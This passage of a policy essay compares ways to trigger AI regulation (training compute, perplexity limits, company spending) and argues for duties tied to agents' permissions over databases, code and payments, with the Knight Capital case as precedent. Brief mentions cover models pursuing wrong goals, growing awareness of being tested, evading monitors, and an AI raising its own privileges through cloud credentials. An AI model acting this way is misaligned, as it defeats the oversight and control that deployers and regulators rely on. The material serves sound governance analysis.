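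Distillation is one reason companies behind the frontier can keep up cheaply. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' lead. It lists other ways they benefit from that lead, including efficiency gains that American companies have already proved.

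A model's training compute can also be high relative to its capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models also cross a fixed threshold. SB 1047's drafters tried to prevent this by adding a second condition, that the training compute cost at least $100 million.

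Training compute is still useful. Among models of similar design from the same period, more compute tends to mean more ability, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. That makes compute adequate for a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, but far from adequate as the basis for a ban.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a number that should follow ability more closely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman included it in a wider proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30. Altman and Brockman want evolving limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and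 the main criterion for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman favour measuring progress with perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before it saw them. Multiplying these gives 1/64. The cube root, because there are three tokens, is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse of that, or 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. For *n* tokens the formula is

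perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that predicted everything with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as they usually are, the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to that point lowered perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

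Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. This is his best argument for using loss as the measure, because benchmarks test abilities that somebody has thought of, whereas a limit on loss could apply before anyone knows what to test for.

The proposal is far from a legal rule. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date, and OpenAI left open who would enforce a limit. A limit "relative to people" also needs a human score, and perplexity doesn't provide a useful one, because language models were already better than people at guessing the next token when ChatGPT came out. Somebody would have to decide which loss counts as "too far beyond people", reopening the dispute about human-level ability.

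Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. If another model treated the example passage as two tokens and gave the whole passage the same probability, 1/64, its perplexity would be 8 instead of 4, although it predicted the passage equally well. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* relays a concern that OpenAI's own graph may not correct for a change in how its models divide text. Measuring per character would fix this problem. Perplexity also depends on which text is used, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't currently verify OpenAI's figures, because they come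 from the company's private code.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit.

He mainly objects that it misses whatever a model gains after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR used in its assessment.

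| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can do but doesn't limit the most it can do.

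He also thinks the measure is easy to game, since a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues had made the same point two days earlier with the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so the product in the formula would be zero and the perplexity infinite. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices, such as training the model to predict several tokens together.

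The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports his evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's automated tests also found less misaligned behaviour in its larger models, with scores ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates this trend.

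OpenAI had conceded part of this in advance, when Pachocki listed the gains from step-by-step reasoning among perplexity's weaknesses and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". He also offered a partial answer. He describes later training as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created, so a limit on pretraining would at least restrict the supply of new, unexpected ones. The table doesn't refute that, because o3 might have been weaker with a worse pretrained model, but it does show how much ability later training can still draw out.

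Larsen and colleagues still support a limit. They argue that failing to cover later training makes the limit incomplete rather than harmful, and that people would probably notice blatant gaming and could then amend the standard. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so that progress could jump as soon as someone lifted or broke the limit. They also think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If that is right, a perplexity limit would slow the most dangerous kind of progress much less than OpenAI hopes.

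Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all training, whether it can evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would put outside auditors inside the companies as well. This would cover more of the danger but lose much of the simplicity that made a stand-in number attractive. His additions depend on elicitation, on benchmarks that haven't leaked or reached their ceiling, and on estimates of acceleration like the ones that left Anthropic's own threshold in doubt.

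### Regulating the company

In a paper the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating developers instead of trying to identify the dangerous models. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on a defined type of AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could range from publishing safety information to supervision as close as that of a nuclear power plant, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict they should be.

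They think AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, because nothing a maker does after a drug leaves the factory makes that drug riskier. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. In their view, some of the worst AI failures also don't involve the properties of any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee.

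A law that covers the company also does not need to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report for each new one has to specify how much change makes a model new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling. Anthropic's small training runs would not affect its duties, which would depend on its spending.

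The obvious way to evade the law is to divide the research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Banking law, for example, treats companies under common control together, and SB 53 similarly adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that evasion would be especially conspicuous in AI because so few companies are at the frontier.

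A more serious problem with spending triggers is that they miss dangerous developers that spend too little. If companies well behind the frontier can build models that help people make biological weapons, a $1 billion trigger won't cover them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Distillation and falling costs make this scenario more likely every year. A lower trigger would cover more of these companies, but also start-ups that do nothing dangerous.

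The sample statute also relies on a version of "human-level", because it counts spending on research that aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company whose spending is close to $1 billion could argue that some of its projects had a less ambitious aim. But the wording would rarely decide a case against a company like OpenAI, whose charter states the aim openly, so it is much less of a problem here than in a ban.

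### How the three numbers do on the five tests

| | Training compute | Perplexity | Company spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definable | yes, with detailed counting rules | only with a fixed text and method | mostly |
| Observable | by the developer; outsiders guess badly | by the developer | by the developer and its auditors |
| Provable | from computing records | by running the raw model on secret text | from accounts |
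| Applies before harm | before training | roughly forecast before training, measured during it | before training |
| Hard to game | less than it was | no | fairly |

Anthropic's disclosure weakens the case for compute on two of these tests. Faisal reports that outsiders had long overestimated how much compute the largest models needed, so a regulator couldn't rely on outside estimates to catch a company that under-reports. Heim and Koessler thought compute was hard to game because a company that stayed under the limit would end up with a weaker model. That is still true at any one moment, but Anthropic stayed under 10^26 with models that advanced the frontier.

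Perplexity probably tracks a pretrained model's underlying strength better than compute does, because it also reflects improvements in training methods. It is a worse legal trigger, because a company can easily raise the number on purpose. Spending does best on the five tests overall, and it is probably the best of the three for duties such as secure storage, incident reports and access for inspectors. It is a poor basis for banning or approving a particular model, since a rich company can build harmless models.

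All three numbers also describe developers and their models, so they can't be used to distinguish the furniture shop's drafting tool from its refund agent. A law that treats the two differently has to depend on what the shop has connected each one to.

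## What a permission is and who can observe it

An access matrix can record the difference between the furniture shop's drafting tool and its refund agent. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes this matrix as a table with a row for each program or user, a column for each thing that needs protecting, such as a file, and a list of rights in each cell, such as "read" or "write". A permission is one right in one cell, so stating it fully means saying who may act, on what, and how.

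Suppose a company has an agent that answers questions about invoices and refunds customers who overpaid. It has permission to read the customer database, run code on a computer with no outside connections, and initiate payments of up to 500 euros.

| | Customer database | Closed code environment | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | read | execute | initiate payments up to €500 |
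| Address program | read, write | | |
| Accounts clerk | read | | initiate payments up to €5,000 |
| Database administrator | read, write, change permissions | | |

An empty cell means no access. The database software can apply the matrix only if it can identify the program making each request. In Lampson's design, the system itself attaches the sender's identity to every message, so one program can't impersonate another.

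The 500-euro limit is more complicated than a permission like "read". Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, treats restricted access to a resource as ordinary access to an intermediary that enforces the restriction. Here, the agent would have permission to use a small payment program, which forwards requests for up to 500 euros and rejects larger ones. The limit then depends on what the program checks. If it checks each payment but not the day's total, the agent can pay out 2,000 euros in four instalments.

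Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but they also pointed out that the principle leaves fewer programs to check after someone misuses a privilege. If a refund goes to the wrong person, an investigator can start with the agent and the clerk, because nobody else in the matrix can initiate payments.

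Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended starting from no access and adding rights as programs need them. If an administrator forgets to grant a right, the program stops working and somebody complains, but nobody may notice a right the program should not have, because everything seems to work. So even a company that is honest with a regulator may not know about all the permissions its agents hold.

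### Permission and effective authority

The matrix records what each program may do directly. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes these permissions from authority, which also includes what a program can do indirectly. In Miller's later version of the paper's example, Bob has no permission to write to a computer's password file, but Alice does, and she writes whatever Bob asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. Alice and Bob can be programs as well as people.

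The invoice agent could easily be in Bob's position. It isn't allowed to write to the customer database, but suppose the company lets it send requests to the address program. If that program makes every change the agent requests, the agent can in effect rewrite any customer's address. If the program first asks the customer to confirm, the agent can do much less. The matrix is the same in both cases, so an inspector can't distinguish them without knowing how the address program behaves.

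Miller compares several ways to check whether Bob could affect something. Looking up his current permissions is "trivial" but "unsafe", because it misses indirect routes. Working out exactly what he will eventually be able to do is "intractable", because that depends on how every program in between behaves. An inspector can instead assume that each program will carry out any request from another, and follow the chains of permissions. If no chain leads from the agent to writing in the database, the agent cannot write there, at least while the permissions stay the same. If one does, the agent might be able to. This method is easy and safe, but it would reject many harmless arrangements, including the address program that asks for confirmation. Miller therefore prefers to consider how some programs behave, although this takes more work.

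Permissions also change. Saltzer and Schroeder ask how anyone could find out whether a user named O'Hara might get access to a certain file. One has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he may change the list of people with access, whether he may change who controls that list, and so on. Computer scientists have proved that, for some sets of rules, no general procedure can answer such questions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that an AI system able to manage cloud credentials could similarly raise its own privileges.

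Miller and Shapiro note that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, which are very different. They also complain that ordinary computers give a program all the rights of the person who runs it. A solitaire game needs to draw its window and perhaps save a score, but it could also read the player's e-mail. An agent that an employee runs under their own account likewise has all of the employee's permissions, and it may have no row of its own in the company's matrix.

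Tsipursky writes in his Common Dreams article that "authority is easier to observe", but his examples are permissions, such as whether a system can reach a protected database. His claim is much more plausible for permissions than for effective authority.

The word "capability" is also ambiguous. In computer security it can mean an unforgeable token that gives a program access to something, regardless of how skilled the program is. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, counts executing code and altering an agent's permissions as capabilities, although an administrator can grant or refuse the right to do either. A statute that used the word without defining it could cover skills, permissions or both.

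### What a model can do and what its surroundings allow

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a system's "absolute capabilities", which are everything it could do in any surroundings, from its "contextual capabilities", which are what it can do right now with the resources and opportunities available to it (its "affordances"). If a system knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one.

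A system's "reachable capabilities" include whatever it could do after obtaining further affordances from its current situation. A model such as GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself. If it can browse the web, though, it can open an online calculator, so the addition is a reachable capability.

The model behind the invoice agent might be able to write software that attacks other computers. Inside the closed environment, it could run that software but would have nothing to attack. If an engineer connects the environment to the internet to install an update and forgets to disconnect it, the agent can do far more, although nobody has changed the model. A test of the model alone would miss this, which is a good reason to pay attention to permissions. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances, and would also require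 more auditing as absolute capabilities grow.

But affordances are broader than permissions. They include how many people use a system, and a thief who copies a model gives it new affordances without changing anyone's access matrix. Reachable capabilities also depend partly on skill. For example, a model has to work out that a calculator would help and then find one. Two agents with identical rows in the matrix can therefore differ in effective authority, because a strong model might find a way to misuse the address program that a weak one would miss. Measuring effective authority thus requires measuring some ability too, with all the problems of elicitation.

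### Who holds the records

Tsipursky's fourth premise is that permissions are easier to observe than intelligence. Whether this is true depends on who is observing. The evidence of permissions is mostly in account settings, keys and logs. A key is a secret string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove that it is allowed to use that service. A log is a dated list of what a program did. Several parties may each hold part of this evidence.

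| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | text going into and out of the model, including descriptions of its tools | what the account behind each tool allows |
| Agent platform | connected tools, approval settings, records of actions | permissions inside the customer's own systems |
| Business deploying the agent | its accounts, access lists and payment limits | how the model works |
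| Cloud host | keys it has issued, network settings, access logs | systems that run elsewhere |
| User | approvals they gave, some of their own account's rights | most of the company's settings |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, supplies both the model and the surrounding software for ChatGPT Agent. The furniture shop probably depends on three or four other companies, and none of them has the whole matrix.

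How a company stores its matrix also affects how easily someone can check permissions. Most cells are empty, so computers rarely keep the full table. Lampson describes giving each resource a list of who may use it, or giving each program a set of tickets for the resources it may use. With lists, the database administrator can quickly see who has access to the database. Finding everything the invoice agent may use takes longer, because someone has to check every resource, including any the company has forgotten. With tickets, an inspector can look up the agent's permissions directly, but anyone who has copied a ticket can use it too.

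A log can prove that an agent held a permission, since a completed payment shows that the agent was able to pay. But a log with no payments doesn't prove that the agent lacked the permission, because the agent may never have used it. If the agent shares an account with an employee, the log may not show which of them acted. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a clever intruder can undo records of tampering, so a log is better evidence when someone other than the suspect keeps it.

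Account settings have a different weakness, which is that they show only current permissions. Tsipursky wants investigators to be able to reconstruct "what permissions it had" after a serious incident. But an administrator can remove a permission in seconds, so the settings may make the agent look harmless by the time an inspector arrives. The company would need to keep a dated history of every change, in a form that its own administrators can't edit without detection.

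### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what the public can find out about 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates for their ability to pursue complex goals with limited supervision. Each also had write access to a computer, so it could change something outside the chat window. Twelve were chat products with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or device, and 13 were platforms for business agents.

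For each product, they tried to fill in 45 fields from public documents, websites, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, up to the end of 2025. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields in total. Gaps were much more common in the safety fields, where 135 of 240 were empty. Business platforms had the most, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

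| What the public information described | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| detailed records of its actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| a sandbox or virtual machine that isolates it | 9 |
| stable names and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| cryptographic signatures on its web requests | 1 |

These figures measure disclosure, so some of the other products may well have the same features. Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behave. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. Some products will have changed since the end of 2025.

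A more basic reason such an index can't settle the fourth premise is that it describes products, while a permission belongs to a particular installation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. According to its entry, it starts with read-only access and asks before it edits files or executes commands, but the user can switch on automatic approval. A regulator who read every public document about Claude Code would learn its starting settings but not what it may do on a particular engineer's laptop.

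Business platforms have the same problem on a larger scale. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, lets customers build their own agents. These agents need approval for their actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot can't anticipate every use of its platform, and that customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. Better documentation from HubSpot would be useful, but a regulator could not learn from it which customers had turned approval off.

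### What an inspector would need

Somebody therefore has to look inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. To check the invoice agent, an inspector would need at least:

- a list of the accounts and keys that the agent uses, and of everything they open
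- the names of the people and programs that can change those permissions
- a dated history of the changes
- logs, preferably including some that another company keeps
- enough information about the address program and similar tools to judge what they would do for the agent

The inspector could also test a permission directly by using the agent's account to request a payment of 501 euros or to change the address of an invented customer. The test doesn't involve the model, so nobody has to get it to show its full ability or worry that it recognises a test. A refusal is much stronger evidence than a model's failure on a test, because payment software that correctly enforces a 500-euro limit will refuse 501 euros every time. This is probably the best argument for the fourth premise.

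The test covers only the route that the inspector tried. Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because it means showing that one has anticipated every possible threat. An inspector can prove that the agent may read the database by reading one record. To prove that the agent cannot alter it, the inspector would have to rule out the address program, a forgotten key and a clerk who types in whatever the agent suggests.

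The invoice agent's three rights also leave different amounts of outside evidence. Payments are the easiest to verify, because the bank has its own records. If the company rents its closed environment from a cloud host, the host can show how the environment was configured and what it was connected to. If the environment runs on the company's own computers, the inspector must rely much more on the company. Reading a database may leave no trace except in the company's own log.

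Cryptographic signatures could provide some of the missing evidence. ChatGPT Agent, the only product in the index that uses them, signs each web request so the receiving website can confirm where it came from. Staufer and colleagues think the lack of signatures in other products makes it much harder to prove what an agent did. But a signature that identifies the product behind a request doesn't show what else the agent was allowed to do.

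So the fourth premise is largely true of direct permissions, as long as the observer is the company that granted them or an inspector with a legal right to its records. Such an inspector can verify a permission with far less argument than METR needed to estimate Anthropic's rate of progress, and without choosing a human baseline. The premise is mostly false of effective authority. An inspector can sometimes establish that an AI system lacks it, but can often conclude only that the system might have it. Members of the public usually can't observe either direct permissions or effective authority.

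The number of inspections needed could also cancel out some of this advantage. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a regulator could keep staff at each one. But many thousands of businesses could deploy agents, and any of them can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon. A regulator would have to inspect a sample of these businesses, or rely on their own reports and risk the "null compliance" that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes.

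## Writing duties around database access, code execution and payments

Tsipursky's fifth premise is that regulators can write clear duties around permissions. One way to test this is to write some. The invoice agent in the access matrix can open a customer database, run code and start a payment, which are the three permissions he mentions most often. A law could attach a separate duty to each.

### Three model duties

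| | Database access | Code execution | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | the agent's account can open a database that holds personal data or supports a live service | the agent can run code or commands that no person has reviewed | the agent can start a payment |
| What the company must do | give read-only access by default; allow changes only to named tables, until a set date, with a named person's approval; keep a backup that the agent can't reach | run the code in a closed environment with no keys to live systems; have a person approve any release to a live system | set a cap per payment and per day in the payment software; have a named person approve the amount and payee of anything above it |
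| What record proves it | a dated history of permissions and approvals; a log of changes that the agent can't edit | the environment's settings and their history; a log of commands; signed approvals for releases | the caps and every change to them; approvals; the bank's own statements |
| What counts as a breach | the account can change data with no current approval on file | the environment contains a live key or has an unlisted outside connection | the software would let the agent exceed a cap without approval |

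Each breach depends on how the company has set up its software, so an inspector can find one before anything goes wrong. If a test request for 501 euros goes through without approval, the company has broken the payments duty even if its agent has never overpaid anyone.

A company can also break these duties by accident, for example when an administrator forgets to withdraw a permission after a project ends. A civil fine would make more sense for such mistakes than prison, which would be far too harsh, with a large reduction for companies that find and report their own mistakes. Without that reduction, companies would have a reason not to look for them.

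The spending cap is the hardest part to write. A statutory cap of 500 euros would be too low for an airline that refunds thousands of expensive tickets, and might be too high for a kiosk. But if each company chooses its own cap, a careless one could choose ten million euros. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) includes a case study of a payroll agent from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the company sets a ceiling equal to total base salaries plus a margin. A law could similarly require a company to base its cap on its ordinary payments and write down the reasoning. In Kaplow's terms, the trigger would still be a rule, but the size of the cap would be a standard.

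The daily cap should cover all of a company's agents together, because ten agents with a cap of 2,000 euros each can spend 20,000 between them.

### Which agents get which duties

Tsipursky's Common Dreams article describes the two ends of his scale, a memo summariser and an agent in production systems, but says little about the cases between them. The model duties cover those cases.

| Agent | What it can do | Duties |
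|---|---|---|
| Memo summariser | read the text a user pastes in | none of the three |
| Records assistant | read a customer database | database |
| Invoice agent | read the database, run code in a closed environment, pay up to €500 | all three |
| Production agent | change live data, release code, make purchases | all three, plus rate limits, a tested shutdown procedure and independent tests before deployment |

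The same product can move between rows. If a company lets its memo summariser search the personnel files, the summariser becomes a records assistant, although its name, model and purpose haven't changed.

Dayos, a software company in the IMDA framework, sorts its agent's work in a similar way. It replaced its internal IT help desk with an agent and scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes releases to production and changes to permissions. This is stricter than Tsipursky's top tier, where an agent may take such actions under heavy controls.

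Dayos's scoring treats a password reset as low-risk because someone can reverse it. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, though, the company can take back the account, but it can't recover whatever the impostor has copied. A password reset would rank as higher-risk under a permission trigger because it changes who can get into a system.

### The market access rule

American financial regulators have used a permission as a trigger since 2010. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) sets out Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. It covers any broker or dealer that can trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers and sellers in a similar way. The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the broker's trading program is, so the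 rule covers a person typing in orders for clients, a simple script and a high-speed trading algorithm.

The SEC was worried about speed. Its release describes a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Some brokers also let customers such as hedge funds send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, which traders called "naked" access. Some of these brokers relied on the customer's assurance that it had suitable controls.

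The rule ended naked access. A broker must now have automatic controls that check each order before it reaches the market and are designed to block orders that look like mistakes or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. It must also keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. So the rule has the same four parts as the model duties. Its trigger is very clear, but the duty is a standard, since the controls have to be "reasonably designed". The SEC chose that wording so that a firm serving small investors could have different controls from one serving high-speed traders.

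### Knight Capital

The rule had applied to Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, for just over a year when a software mistake cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to the firm's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

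The router still contained a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The feature had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code elsewhere and didn't test whether the old feature still worked without it. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the switch that had once turned the old feature on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

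When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server ran the old feature, which no longer stopped when it should have. While processing 212 small orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. The losses came to about $10 million a minute and pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

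In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost Knight. The SEC also censured the firm and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

The trigger worked well. Whether Knight had market access was not the deciding issue in the case, and the SEC did not have to assess the router's intelligence. The router was an ordinary program with an old fault, so no capability threshold would have covered it. But the clear rule had applied to Knight for a year, and Knight still had not built the controls it required.

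Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing connected that limit to the router, so the router went on trading. The firm's main monitoring tool depended on people watching a screen, which didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The server fault had caused an internal system to send staff 97 automatic e-mails before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market. While its engineers looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on the old feature there as well.

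Knight's paperwork was also inadequate. In its compliance review, the firm listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router failed. The chief executive signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply, when the rule required him to certify that the controls did comply. The SEC found that this was a drafting error he hadn't noticed. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem without looking for similar ones.

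The case suggests that the model duties should require the company to build the invoice agent's cap into the software that sends the money, because a cap in a report or on a screen won't stop a payment. The software should check the cap at the last point before a payment leaves the company. The company should also write down who can disconnect the agent and when they should do so, and test the cap by trying to break it, because a list of controls won't show which ones are missing.

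We can't tell from one accident whether the market access rule works overall, because nobody counts the faulty orders that brokers' controls have blocked. But compliance is patchy. In its guidance *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists failings it finds at firms. Some set limits too high for their business or can't document why a limit is reasonable. Others lack proper procedures for raising a limit during the day and making sure it comes back down. A company that set its own cap for an AI agent could easily make the same mistakes.

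### A rule for authorising payments

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, attaches duties to starting a payment. A payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to it. When a customer starts an electronic payment, the bank or other payment provider generally has to check the customer's identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. For a remote payment, the check has to be tied to the exact amount and payee, so an intruder can't use the customer's approval of a €40 purchase to send €4,000 to someone else.

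The detailed rules let a provider skip the check for remote payments of up to €30. To stop a thief from making many small payments, the provider must check again once the skipped payments exceed €100 in total or five in a row, depending on which limit it uses. The payments duty has a daily cap for the same reason.

If a customer denies authorising a payment, the directive also requires the provider to prove that it checked the customer's identity and recorded the payment correctly. A record that somebody used the customer's card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A law on agents could likewise require the company to produce the approval for a large payment, instead of requiring the regulator to prove that nobody approved it.

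However, these rules wouldn't always require a person to approve the invoice agent's payments. Businesses can use dedicated payment systems without the two-way check if the national authority is satisfied that they are equally secure. A company that automates its payments would probably use such a system, so the payments duty should cover it as well.

### Official texts on AI agents

Singapore's framework is the closest official text to the model duties. IMDA, the government's media and technology authority, first published it in January 2026 and revised it in May and June with feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is how far the agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal. It recommends least privilege, treats write access as riskier than read access, and suggests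 running code in closed environments with limited access to networks and data. In one example, an agent needs human approval for any payment above a set amount.

Like Tsipursky, IMDA prefers limits in software to written instructions. The framework recommends refusing an action by default when the approval system fails, for example because the supervisor can't be reached. The framework is guidance and is not legally binding. The law firm CMS calls it a "best-practice guide" in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

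China's approach is harder to classify. On May 8, 2026, the country's internet regulator and two other government bodies issued a document on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes it as guidelines, while the document's Chinese title calls it "implementation opinions". Huxiu's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that the document covers permission management and digital identities for agents, and that agents must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

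That limit is weaker than it sounds, because an agent with full control of a user's bank account can empty it without exceeding its permissions. The model duties would set a minimum level of protection even for a company that wanted to grant an agent every permission. The commentary gives some examples that are closer to these duties, though they are its own illustrations and not government rules. One sends payments above 50,000 yuan to a person for approval, and another delays the deletion of more than 100 files by five minutes and notifies an administrator. The delay is a clever compromise, since the agent can carry on unless somebody objects.

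The opinions set policy for agencies and industry but are not a statute with penalties for companies. Binding rules may follow. In Sinocism's translation, the opinions support writing mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the government's 2026 legislative plan also called for faster progress on AI laws.

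The EU AI Act is binding, but permissions don't trigger its duties. Its heaviest duties for AI systems apply to uses that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act, however much it can spend. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) concludes that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. It describes gaps in five areas: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

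Some of these gaps directly concern permissions. The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but an agent that has already placed an order or moved money may have no safe state to return to. A spending cap works better because it applies before the money moves. The Act also relies mainly on human attention for oversight, but people can't follow an agent that acts much faster than they do. Gardhouse and Oueslati think real control needs automatic logs and software that detects unusual behaviour. The developer of a powerful model has to address the risk that it will be misused for cyberattacks. A company that builds an agent on that model has only general cybersecurity duties, even though it often decides which tools the agent can use.

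The Act's privacy rules have a similar problem. They are written for a company that collects a fixed set of data for a known purpose before the system goes live, but an agent keeps gathering data as it works. The database duty would help a little by limiting which records the agent can reach, but it wouldn't limit what the agent does with those records.

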